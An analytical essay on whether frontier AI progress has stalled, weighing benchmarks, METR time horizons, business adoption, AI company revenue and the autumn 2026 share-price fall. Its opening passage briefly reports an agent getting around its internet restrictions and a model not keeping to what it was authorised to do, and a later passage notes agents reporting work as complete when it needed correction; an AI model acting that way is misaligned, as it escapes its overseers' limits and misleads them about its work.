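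Developers may also hold models back. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and in September it announced a wider pause after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that month that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Public charts therefore have no new OpenAI flagship between GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That gap lasted only weeks, but a longer one could be mistaken for a plateau.

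Public models can understate a lab's progress. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's data included three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. That argument fails once the internal models are included. The public record hid an acceleration in this case, and it could also hide ordinary progress.

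Finally, people may like a new model less than the old one. Zvi concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. Ease of use matters to customers and to OpenAI's sales, but it is poor evidence about frontier capability, because a developer can fix a model's manner or habits in the next version without making it more capable.

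### A test for a plateau

These false alarms suggest what a real one would need:

*Frontier capability has probably stalled if, for at least eighteen months, the best systems, released or not, gain almost nothing on several tests that still have room for improvement, while developers keep increasing their compute and nobody is deliberately holding back.*

The eighteen-month threshold is a judgement. GPT-4's flat spell lasted about twelve months, so a one-year threshold would have given a false alarm. Eighteen months is also long enough for the measures to distinguish a halt from noise. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, Epoch's index would gain more than 20 points in that time, and a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow more than twentyfold. METR's confidence intervals often stretch by a factor of two in each direction, which could hide a single doubling but not a twentyfold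 increase. If each doubling took twice as long, the horizon would still grow nearly fivefold, a marked slowdown that would not count as a plateau under this test.

A test cannot show progress if every model passes it or every model fails it. Every model currently fails METR's evaluation-design task, but models could have improved a good deal at it without yet producing anything that METR's staff would use. Graded scores would help to show such improvement.

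The conditions about compute and deliberate holds exclude flat lines that could end quickly, once new funding arrived or a developer resumed work.

The test is too slow to detect a plateau that began last summer. Outsiders also cannot check the part about unreleased systems unless developers give them access. METR could report on Anthropic's internal models because the company invited it, and even then the public has to take much of the analysis on trust. But the test does rule out calling a plateau after one disappointing launch. As of early December 2026, its first condition is not met, because the leading models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

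### The case that progress is slower than it looks

The measures mostly use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Lee points out that office work is seldom like that. Goals change halfway through, tasks depend on other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Developers have made their largest recent gains with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and so works best where a computer can check the result. Capability could keep rising on easily checked tasks and stall on everything else, and both the index and the older time horizons would largely miss the stall.

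Naam makes the strongest version of this argument, using figures on how agents perform inside AI companies. He read OpenAI's first such figures, published in September 2026, as flat, but now describes slow growth based on the longer series published in November. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's horizons from index scores gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some gap was expected, because METR's human times come from generally skilled people and an expert doing familiar work may be up to ten times faster. That difference alone can't explain a factor of 33.

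Yet the same data also show fast progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we put those two bands into METR's formula, treating them as tasks of just under three and just under six hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. That is a doubling roughly every five months, not much slower than on the benchmarks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two data points for each month, and it extrapolates a long way down to short tasks. But it suggests that both accounts can be right, because agents got much better at sometimes finishing long jobs and only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones.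 Researchers are also likely to hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

The success rate also varied widely by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and experiment planning, and that work they report as complete can need substantial correction. Epoch AI has likewise found that AI cannot yet automate Epoch's own work.

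METR has found similar limits on a task where progress is easy to measure but new ideas are hard to find. In a test described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to improve on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that survived checking, and the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that a 1% gain by humans costs about $2,500, with a lot of uncertainty. The results are unimpressive, although newer models made real improvements where older ones had made none.

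All of this is evidence that AI is less able than the headline horizons imply, and perhaps improving more slowly at the work that matters most. But AI can be less able than expected and still be improving, and none of these sources reports a halt. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding will take much more work. The most useful evidence would be series like OpenAI's from several developers, continued long enough to apply the eighteen-month test to real work.

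Progress on benchmarks may also slow soon. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, calculated in early 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute. While that share is small, a developer can multiply the compute it uses for reinforcement learning many times over without buying more chips. Going from 1% to 50% of the total, for example, is a fiftyfold increase. Once the share is large, that compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

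The reasoning is sound but doesn't account for new methods, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl thought the success of reasoning models made further discoveries of that kind more likely. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, though METR has little confidence in that finding and changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment. Even if the post is right, a threefold annual increase would still lengthen time horizons about fivefold in eighteen months.

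## Does slow adoption or weak revenue show that capability has stalled?

Most people never look at benchmarks and judge AI by whether it has changed their own workplace or whether the companies selling it make money. By both measures, the results look modest compared with the test scores. This is weak evidence that capability has stalled, because people usually take time to adopt a new technology, sometimes decades. It is still some evidence, because one reason a company might not use an AI system is that the system can't do the job.

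### Why use lags behind ability

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to try to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not benefit much until the 1920s.

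A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, often in buildings several storeys high. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved only a little fuel. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. That required new buildings and people who knew how to design them, and owners were slow to abandon factories that still worked. Motors improved and electricity became much cheaper over those decades, but a good deal of the delay came from the time it took to replace the factories.

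Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how such a delay distorts economic statistics. Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI. Its sales fall by a tenth and its payroll stays the same, so its recorded productivity falls even though the ten are building something valuable. Later, when the company benefits from what they built, its recorded productivity overstates the improvement. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape. The paper estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

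The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the same history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished the invention of new methods, the building of applications, and diffusion, and argued that each has its own speed limit. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Benchmarks mostly track invention, so scores can rise while adoption stays flat. They also claimed that slow diffusion limits the danger from AI, which is a separate question.

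For a company today, the lag consists of fairly ordinary work. Someone has to adapt a general model to a particular task and connect it to the company's records, managers have to decide who does what, employees need training, and lawyers and insurers have to settle who pays for a mistake. Goldman Sachs found in August 2026 that 86% of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 77% of the owners wanted more training and resources, and 74% of those using AI had no formal policy on it. These owners are not typical of American small-business owners and are probably keener on new tools than most.

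Companies also have to decide how much of the AI's work to check, and this can keep use flat while ability climbs. Suppose a task takes an employee *h* hours, checking the AI's attempt takes *c* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. If the employee redoes the failures, and the AI itself costs almost nothing, the expected time is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

This is less than *h* only if *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. When checking takes a third as long as the task, an AI that succeeds 40% of the time is already worth using. When checking takes as long as the task, the company saves time only by not checking, and then it has to worry about mistakes that nobody notices. If each one costs as much as *L* hours of work, using the AI unchecked makes sense only if

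*p* > 1 − *h*/*L*

If a mistake costs a hundred times as much as the labour the AI would save, the AI is worth using only if it succeeds more than 99% of the time. Its success rate could improve from 50% to 98%, and a company would still be right not to use it.

### What the adoption surveys count

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by American businesses. Every two weeks it sends questions to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, and about 20,000 answer. Until autumn 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to the think tank EIG, the share that said yes rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and 17.3% said yes. Nearly all of that jump must have come from the new wording, since the old figure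 had been rising by about a third of a percentage point a month.

By early October 2026 the share of firms using AI had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is a rise of 7.3 points (42%) in eleven months, compared with 3.9 points (68%) in the last year of the old question. Growth was faster in points but slower in percentage terms, and the two questions measure different things. Businesses' own expectations are a better benchmark. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper on answers from November 2025 to January 2026, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The actual share in early May was 19.8%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). If adoption fell short of expectations, the gap was small.

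The Census figures have already produced one false alarm. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart on which AI use at large companies appeared to be falling. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) redrew it in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* with data released in October 2026. His chart showed that use had risen steadily at firms of every size since the survey question changed, reaching 40.7% among those with at least 250 employees. Large firms are rare, so a single fortnight's survey in late 2025 included only about 440 of them, which gives a margin of error of around three percentage points either way at the adoption rates of the time. Willison averages several rounds, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

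Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three figures from the end of 2025: about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the workforce was employed by a firm that used AI. These can all be true because big firms use AI the most, and the 0.9% of American firms with 250 or more employees employ over half of all workers, while about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) counts payments instead of survey answers, and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026.

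Much of this use is shallow. In late 2025 only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day of the previous week. Among firms with AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Some 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with it. Even if AI doubled what they got done in those hours, their total output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%. With so little use, the productivity figures would be much the same whether the models were mediocre or excellent.

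In McKinsey's 2026 survey, as reported in Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, only 37% of respondents said AI had raised operating profit, little changed from the year before. Among respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Large and small companies could buy the same models, so this difference can't come from what the models can do in general, though it may come partly from the kinds of work the companies have for them.

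The most quoted figure, that 95% of AI pilots fail, is also the weakest. It unsettled investors in August 2025 and comes from an MIT NANDA report based on interviews, a survey of business leaders and a review of about 300 public AI projects. Accounts of the sample size differ. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, by the blogger strangecosmos, repeats the press account of 150 interviews and 350 survey responses, while the report itself lists 52 organisations interviewed and 153 survey responses.

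The researchers found that 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had used one successfully. They counted a tool as a success if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit. The other 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded. General chatbots did far better, with half of organisations piloting one and 40% adopting one. A project could also count as a failure because it was too new to have affected the accounts, or because nobody had measured its effect. The report is decent evidence that companies struggled with custom tools in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about AI in general and no evidence about whether the models were improving.

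### More activity than output

Even where people use AI heavily, the benefits to individuals don't always reach their company. Programming offers the best evidence, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match.

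One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work of releasing software. Suppose it makes up a share *s* of the work, and AI makes it *k* times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Total output then rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

An increase of 180% means that *k* is 2.8, and releases rise by 30% if *s* is about 0.36. So the results are what we should expect if writing code was a little over a third of the work and people still had to design, test, review and approve everything at the old speed. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only about 56%. This calculation assumes that the extra coding activity was useful work, but some of the code could be poor or unnecessary, and the flat downloads suggest that people didn't especially want the extra software.

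The randomised trials from 2025 and earlier gave conflicting results on whether AI makes programmers more productive. Across three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the margin of error was wide. The 19% slowdown that Scherer cited comes from a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them 20% faster. Many business surveys collect such beliefs, which can evidently be wrong even about whether AI sped people up or slowed them down. Both results also come from older tools, and the study of coding activity suggests that later tools changed programmers' work much more.

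### Low revenue and insufficient revenue

Whether a company's revenue is too low depends on what it spends. In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure alone, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports from the company's share prospectus that it had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure. That spending fell from about 160% of revenue to 57%, even though Anthropic bought far more compute.

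The latest quarterly results for the two largest independent developers look like this:

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The OpenAI figures come from Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, and Anthropic's from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic also counts as sales everything that customers pay for its models through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).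 Since cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, the true gap in sales may be much smaller.

OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar it earned, and its operating loss was about nineteen times Anthropic's, but the two companies' best models were equally capable. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October with 169 points, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The losses reflect how much each company spends and whom it sells to. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5% of its weekly users.

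Even revenue figures can change without any change in the business. In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at about $50 billion. That was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Critics reasonably questioned whether the business was as strong as its managers claimed, but OpenAI's models had not got worse in that month.

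Anthropic's return to a loss doesn't suggest a lack of demand. The company blames the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. A company that pays extra for compute in a hurry is usually short of capacity to serve its customers or train its models. Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion over nine months is even less informative. About $94 billion of it arose because the company's valuation rose, which made the notes that investors can convert into its shares more valuable, and accountants record that increase as a loss.

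Anthropic's serious financial risk comes from its spending commitments. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the time, so the next year looks safe, but later years depend on growth. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* recalls that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that a company that had bought compute for tenfold annual revenue growth could go bankrupt if its revenue grew only fivefold. Growth of 47% a quarter comes to about 4.7-fold a year, slightly below that fivefold rate.

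### Patel's argument that slow uptake means missing abilities

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel regards the appeal to slow diffusion as an excuse. In his view, companies don't use AI more widely because the models aren't good enough. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Companies hire people all the time, although it is hard to tell in advance who will be good, and new employees take months to become useful.
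2. An AI as able as a human employee would be easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and a company that had tested one copy would know what it was getting from the rest.
3. The world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would gladly spend trillions on such a system.
4. AI developers' revenues were about ten thousand times too small, so no such system existed.

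Patel thinks the main ability models lack is learning on the job. Developers pay for simulated workplaces in which models practise using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel points out that humans don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argues that if models will soon learn as people do, this practice is a waste of money, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

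One way to test the argument is to imagine a perfect model, which can do any computer-based job as well as a good employee and learns as it goes, and ask which delays would remain. Training staff would matter much less, because the model would adapt to them. A company wouldn't have to reorganise before it saw any benefit, since it could give the model a job description and a login, much as factory owners first fitted a motor to the old shafts. The model could also write the software that connects it to the company's records.

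Other delays would remain. Someone must still be answerable when a doctor's or an engineer's work goes wrong, and the law often requires a licensed human. Buyers can't see that a model is perfect, so they would want to watch it work for a while, though one company's experience would help the next. Companies would have to redesign themselves to get the larger gains, as they did with electric motors. There might also be too few computers. The chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 and 170 million agents at once on the best models, according to an estimate in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The world has many more knowledge workers than that.

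So Patel is right about a large part of the delay. Training, reorganisation and checking are costly mostly because current models are unreliable and don't learn, so it is misleading to list them as though they were unrelated to ability. Epoch AI's test of whether models could do its own work also supports him. Researchers gave six models 11 real tasks, with their own workspaces and about the same background information as a new employee would get. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, even though the tasks involved no legal review or reorganisation. The models did best on coding and data analysis and fell short on designing experiments and interpreting results. The NANDA report likewise blamed AI tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working.

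Patel's fourth step is weaker, because spending on AI can be far below the value of human labour even if models lack only one or two essential abilities. As the calculations about checking showed, the last few points of reliability can decide whether a company uses AI at all. Such thresholds would produce the pattern Zvi expected in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an earlier essay of Patel's, in which capabilities, diffusion or both grow exponentially but results are very uneven until parts of the economy suddenly catch up.

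Even if every step is correct, the argument is about how capable the models are at one moment, so it can't show that capability has stalled. Patel himself was only moderately pessimistic about the short term and extremely optimistic about the long term.

The gap Patel described between AI revenue and knowledge workers' pay has since narrowed quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion between July and September 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, they earn about 280 times that, whereas Patel put the gap at about ten thousand times. Strangecosmos had similarly argued that developers had already spent three years looking for profitable uses of language models, so existing abilities were unlikely to yield many more. By that reasoning, the surge in revenue since then is a sign that the models improved.

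### When revenue is fair evidence of capability

Revenue is most informative about capability when the same customers pay more over time. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Some of that growth came from more employees at those companies using the same tools, but falling prices make it hard to explain all of it that way. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about thirteenfold a year. If Anthropic's models had stopped improving and it had to cut prices at that rate, it would have needed to sell about 150 times as much to grow its revenue twelvefold, as it did. It is much more plausible that customers were paying for better models.

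Comparing different companies' revenue is far less informative. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion, 36 times the $1.8 billion of the Chinese developer Z.ai. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cybersecurity ability, is only six or seven months behind the leading closed models. People can use an open-weight model without paying its maker, so revenue understates what such models can do. Revenue also doesn't reflect the models that developers use internally.

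The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has described extrapolating AI revenue as one way to predict when AI will match humans. A forecaster extends the growth in AI companies' sales until they reach a level that would make sense only if AI were doing much of the world's paid work, and that date is the forecast. The method is attractive because customers spend their own money, which makes revenue harder to inflate than scores on a benchmark that a developer can train for. Revenue also reflects unreliability and poor judgment, which many tests don't measure. The group's own model relies mainly on METR's time horizons.

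Starting from $108 billion a year, revenue would reach $10 trillion in about three years if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, but in about six and a half years if it doubled each year. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% to 47% between one quarter and the next, so choosing a rate is mostly guesswork. Growth can also slow for reasons other than capability, such as a price war. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

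Flat revenue is therefore weaker evidence of a stall than rising revenue is of progress. Sales could stop growing because of competition, regulation, a recession or a shortage of computers, even as the models improved. And a real stall might not show up in revenue for years, because companies would still be finding uses for the models they already had. Factories were still finding better uses for electric motors four decades after the first power stations opened.

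## Does a fall in AI share prices show that capability has stalled?

Share prices react to news within seconds, so a crash is often the first trouble in AI that the public hears about, but it is hard to interpret. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and its price can fall because investors expect smaller profits, expect a competitor to earn them, or will pay less for the same profits. A halt in AI progress could cause any of these, but so could many other events, including a sudden advance.

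### What goes into a share price

The simplest textbook formula applies to a company whose payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate:

*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

Here *P* is the share price, *D* is the payment per share that investors expect next year, *r* is the yearly return they require, and *g* is the yearly growth they expect in the payments. The required return is roughly the interest rate on safe government bonds plus an extra return for risk. The formula only works if *r* is larger than *g*.

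Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $5 a share next year, investors require an 8% return, and they expect dividends to grow 6% a year. The share is worth $250. If interest rates rise by one percentage point and the required return rises to 9%, the price drops to about $167. If interest rates stay the same but investors cut their growth forecast to 5%, the price also drops to about $167. Someone who saw only the price would not know which had happened. Shares in fast-growing companies swing so much because, when expected growth is close to the required return, a one-point change in either can cut the price by a third.

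AI capability affects this calculation indirectly. Better models raise sales only if customers find a use for them, and higher sales raise a company's profits only if competitors don't force its prices down. Politics and investors' mood also matter. A ban on new data centres would limit growth, and even the threat of one makes the shares riskier. Frightened investors demand a higher return for taking the same risk.

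Analysts often split a share price into the profit they expect over the next twelve months and the multiple of that profit that investors will pay. Mint reports that between the end of September 2026 and the last weeks of the year, analysts raised their profit forecasts for the chip designer AMD by 23%, yet its shares fell 31%. The multiple dropped from 44 to 25, which more than accounted for the fall.

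That does not rule out fears about capability as a cause. The multiple depends on expected profits more than a year away, which a halt in progress would damage most. But it also depends on interest rates and investors' mood, so we cannot tell from a lower multiple alone which of these changed.

### When AI shares fell because AI improved

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, the fall that Freddie de Boer took as a sign of hype. The Chinese company DeepSeek had built a model comparable to OpenAI's best at what seemed a very low cost, so investors worried that developers would need fewer chips.

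The formula for effective compute shows why this was bad news for a chipmaker but good news for capability. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, developers can get the same effective compute from half as many chips, or twice as much from the same number. Chip sales could therefore have halved without any loss of capability, but developers kept buying and Nvidia's sales kept growing.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2026. Google published TurboQuant, a method for shrinking the data that a model holds in memory while it runs, and shares in memory-chip makers fell. A method that lets the same hardware serve more users is an advance, even if hardware sellers don't welcome it.

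Other falls came from investors' guesses about who would earn the profits. In early 2026, Anthropic extended Claude Cowork, an agent that does office tasks, into areas such as legal work. Software companies' shares fell because investors thought customers might stop paying for specialised programs if an agent could do the same job. In July, AI shares fell after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Free models like this make it harder for the leading American developers to keep their prices up. The European Central Bank has since listed competition from cheaper AI models among the threats to current valuations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

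AI shares also fell in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow frontier development. Fewer or later training runs would reduce demand for chips. But he wanted to slow down because he thought capability was rising too fast for safety work to keep up, so a fall prompted by his call would not be a sign that capability had stalled.

Fear of capable AI can even raise some share prices. Shares in networking companies rose 4.2% on 3 December 2026, after the US National Security Agency urged companies to replace their encryption sooner because of risks from AI, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Narrowly Mixed Following Choppy Trading Day*.

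### The fall of autumn 2026

The US chip index, which tracks American-listed semiconductor companies, more than doubled in the year to mid-June 2026 and then began to slip. The Nasdaq, a broader index dominated by technology companies, reached a record high on 6 October. By 20 November it had fallen 18% and was below its level at the start of January, according to KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*.

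The Nasdaq fell about 10% in the last week, its largest weekly drop since March 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff*. Nvidia fell nearly 14% on the Friday alone. LB.ua's *Акції американських технологічних компаній упали після IPO Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has lost almost half its value, or $2.8 trillion, since early October, and that the chip index is 43% below its June peak.

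Asian markets had fallen further. In a note of 27 November, the Indian brokerage JM Financial calculated that the main South Korean index was 48.5% below its peak for the year. The memory-chip maker SK Hynix and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, had each lost about 65%. The US chip index was then 40% below its peak, but the S&P 500, which covers large US companies in all industries, was down only 8% (NDTV Profit, 2026). The losses were therefore concentrated among companies that build or finance AI hardware.

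Anthropic went public during this period, selling shares at $83 each in the largest listing ever. The shares rose 17% on 19 November, their first day of trading, and fell 9% the next day. At one point they traded below the offer price. Accounts of the sum raised range from $81 billion to $107 billion, and the larger figure may include shares that Anthropic sold privately at the same time. Many investors had hoped that a successful debut would calm the market, but it did not.

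Nobody can measure exactly why thousands of investors sell, but most of the reported causes fall into four groups.

In September, the US Federal Reserve raised rates for the first time in over three years. By 20 November, traders thought another rise in December was nearly certain. Higher rates hurt AI companies by reducing what investors will pay for distant profits and by making it more expensive to borrow for data centres.

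**Politics.** Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections after promising tougher AI regulation and a slower build-out of data centres. Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, favouring restrictions in 40 of them by JM Financial's count.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a personal scandal that raised security concerns about China. The board reinstated him on 23 November, but he then faced hearings in Congress, where he acknowledged that some of the company's advanced chips had ended up in China.

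In the September quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more on capital investment than they took in as cash from operations, so they had to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Chipmakers also finance their customers. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, and it lends to companies that use the money to buy its chips. *The AI boom had a really bad week*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR (which Anthropic helps to fund) on NHPR's site, describes the fear that trouble at one or two of these companies could set off a chain reaction.

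Two days before the worst losses, the ECB had warned of much the same weaknesses. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concluded that valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing made it hard to gauge real demand. According to ECB figures in Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, the largest cloud companies had issued over $200 billion of bonds in the American market during the year, and technology giants had more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments at the end of June. Much of the debt will fall due after the chips it paid for have gone out of date.

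The ECB compared the shift to borrowing with the dot-com boom and the American mortgage bubble, but did not call AI a bubble. As Croucher (2026) points out in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, the bank also warned that a debt-funded boom could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. Andy DeVries of the research firm CreditSights told Mint that data-centre operators had committed to 171 gigawatts of new capacity, about twice the average forecast of 83 gigawatts for extra demand by 2030.

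None of these reported causes was that AI models had stopped improving. JM Financial attributed the fall to the cost of money, political permission to build and the quality of the financing, and called it "not an earnings sell-off". JM Financial is a brokerage and does more business when its clients feel confident, so its reassurance deserves some caution, but the profit forecasts support it.

Prices then recovered part of the loss. In the last full week of November the Nasdaq gained nearly 7% and Nvidia almost 20%, according to NDTV Profit's *Own A Nasdaq Fund?*. By 3 December the Nasdaq was about 10% below its record. The next morning, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), the Nasdaq fell another 2.4% and Nvidia fell 8.2%, although most American shares rose.

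### The same weeks in the laboratories

METR published its finding of rapid gains on checkable tasks on 20 November, the worst day of the sell-off. OpenAI and Google released new models that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra caught up with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Neither the benchmarks nor METR's results showed any sign of a stall that autumn.

Sales of computing equipment were rising too. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled to $115.8 billion and beat the company's own forecast by a record $7.8 billion. NDTV Profit reports that the four largest American cloud companies expect to spend about $730 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, and that analysts project $935 billion for 2027. These figures show that the fall in share prices had not yet reduced spending on compute, but they do not measure capability, since companies would also buy chips to serve more customers with the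 same models.

The closest thing to bad news about capability came on 3 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, according to the article, which Hindustan Times carries as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*).

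If it is right, OpenAI had a more capable model that did not bring in more money. That fits Zvi's view that GPT-6.2 Astra gained intelligence but became less useful in many ways. Customers may also have moved to Anthropic, or simply not needed more AI that autumn. Two flat months at one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct. The flat months still matter to OpenAI's suppliers, because OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and Oracle and Nvidia count on it as a major customer.

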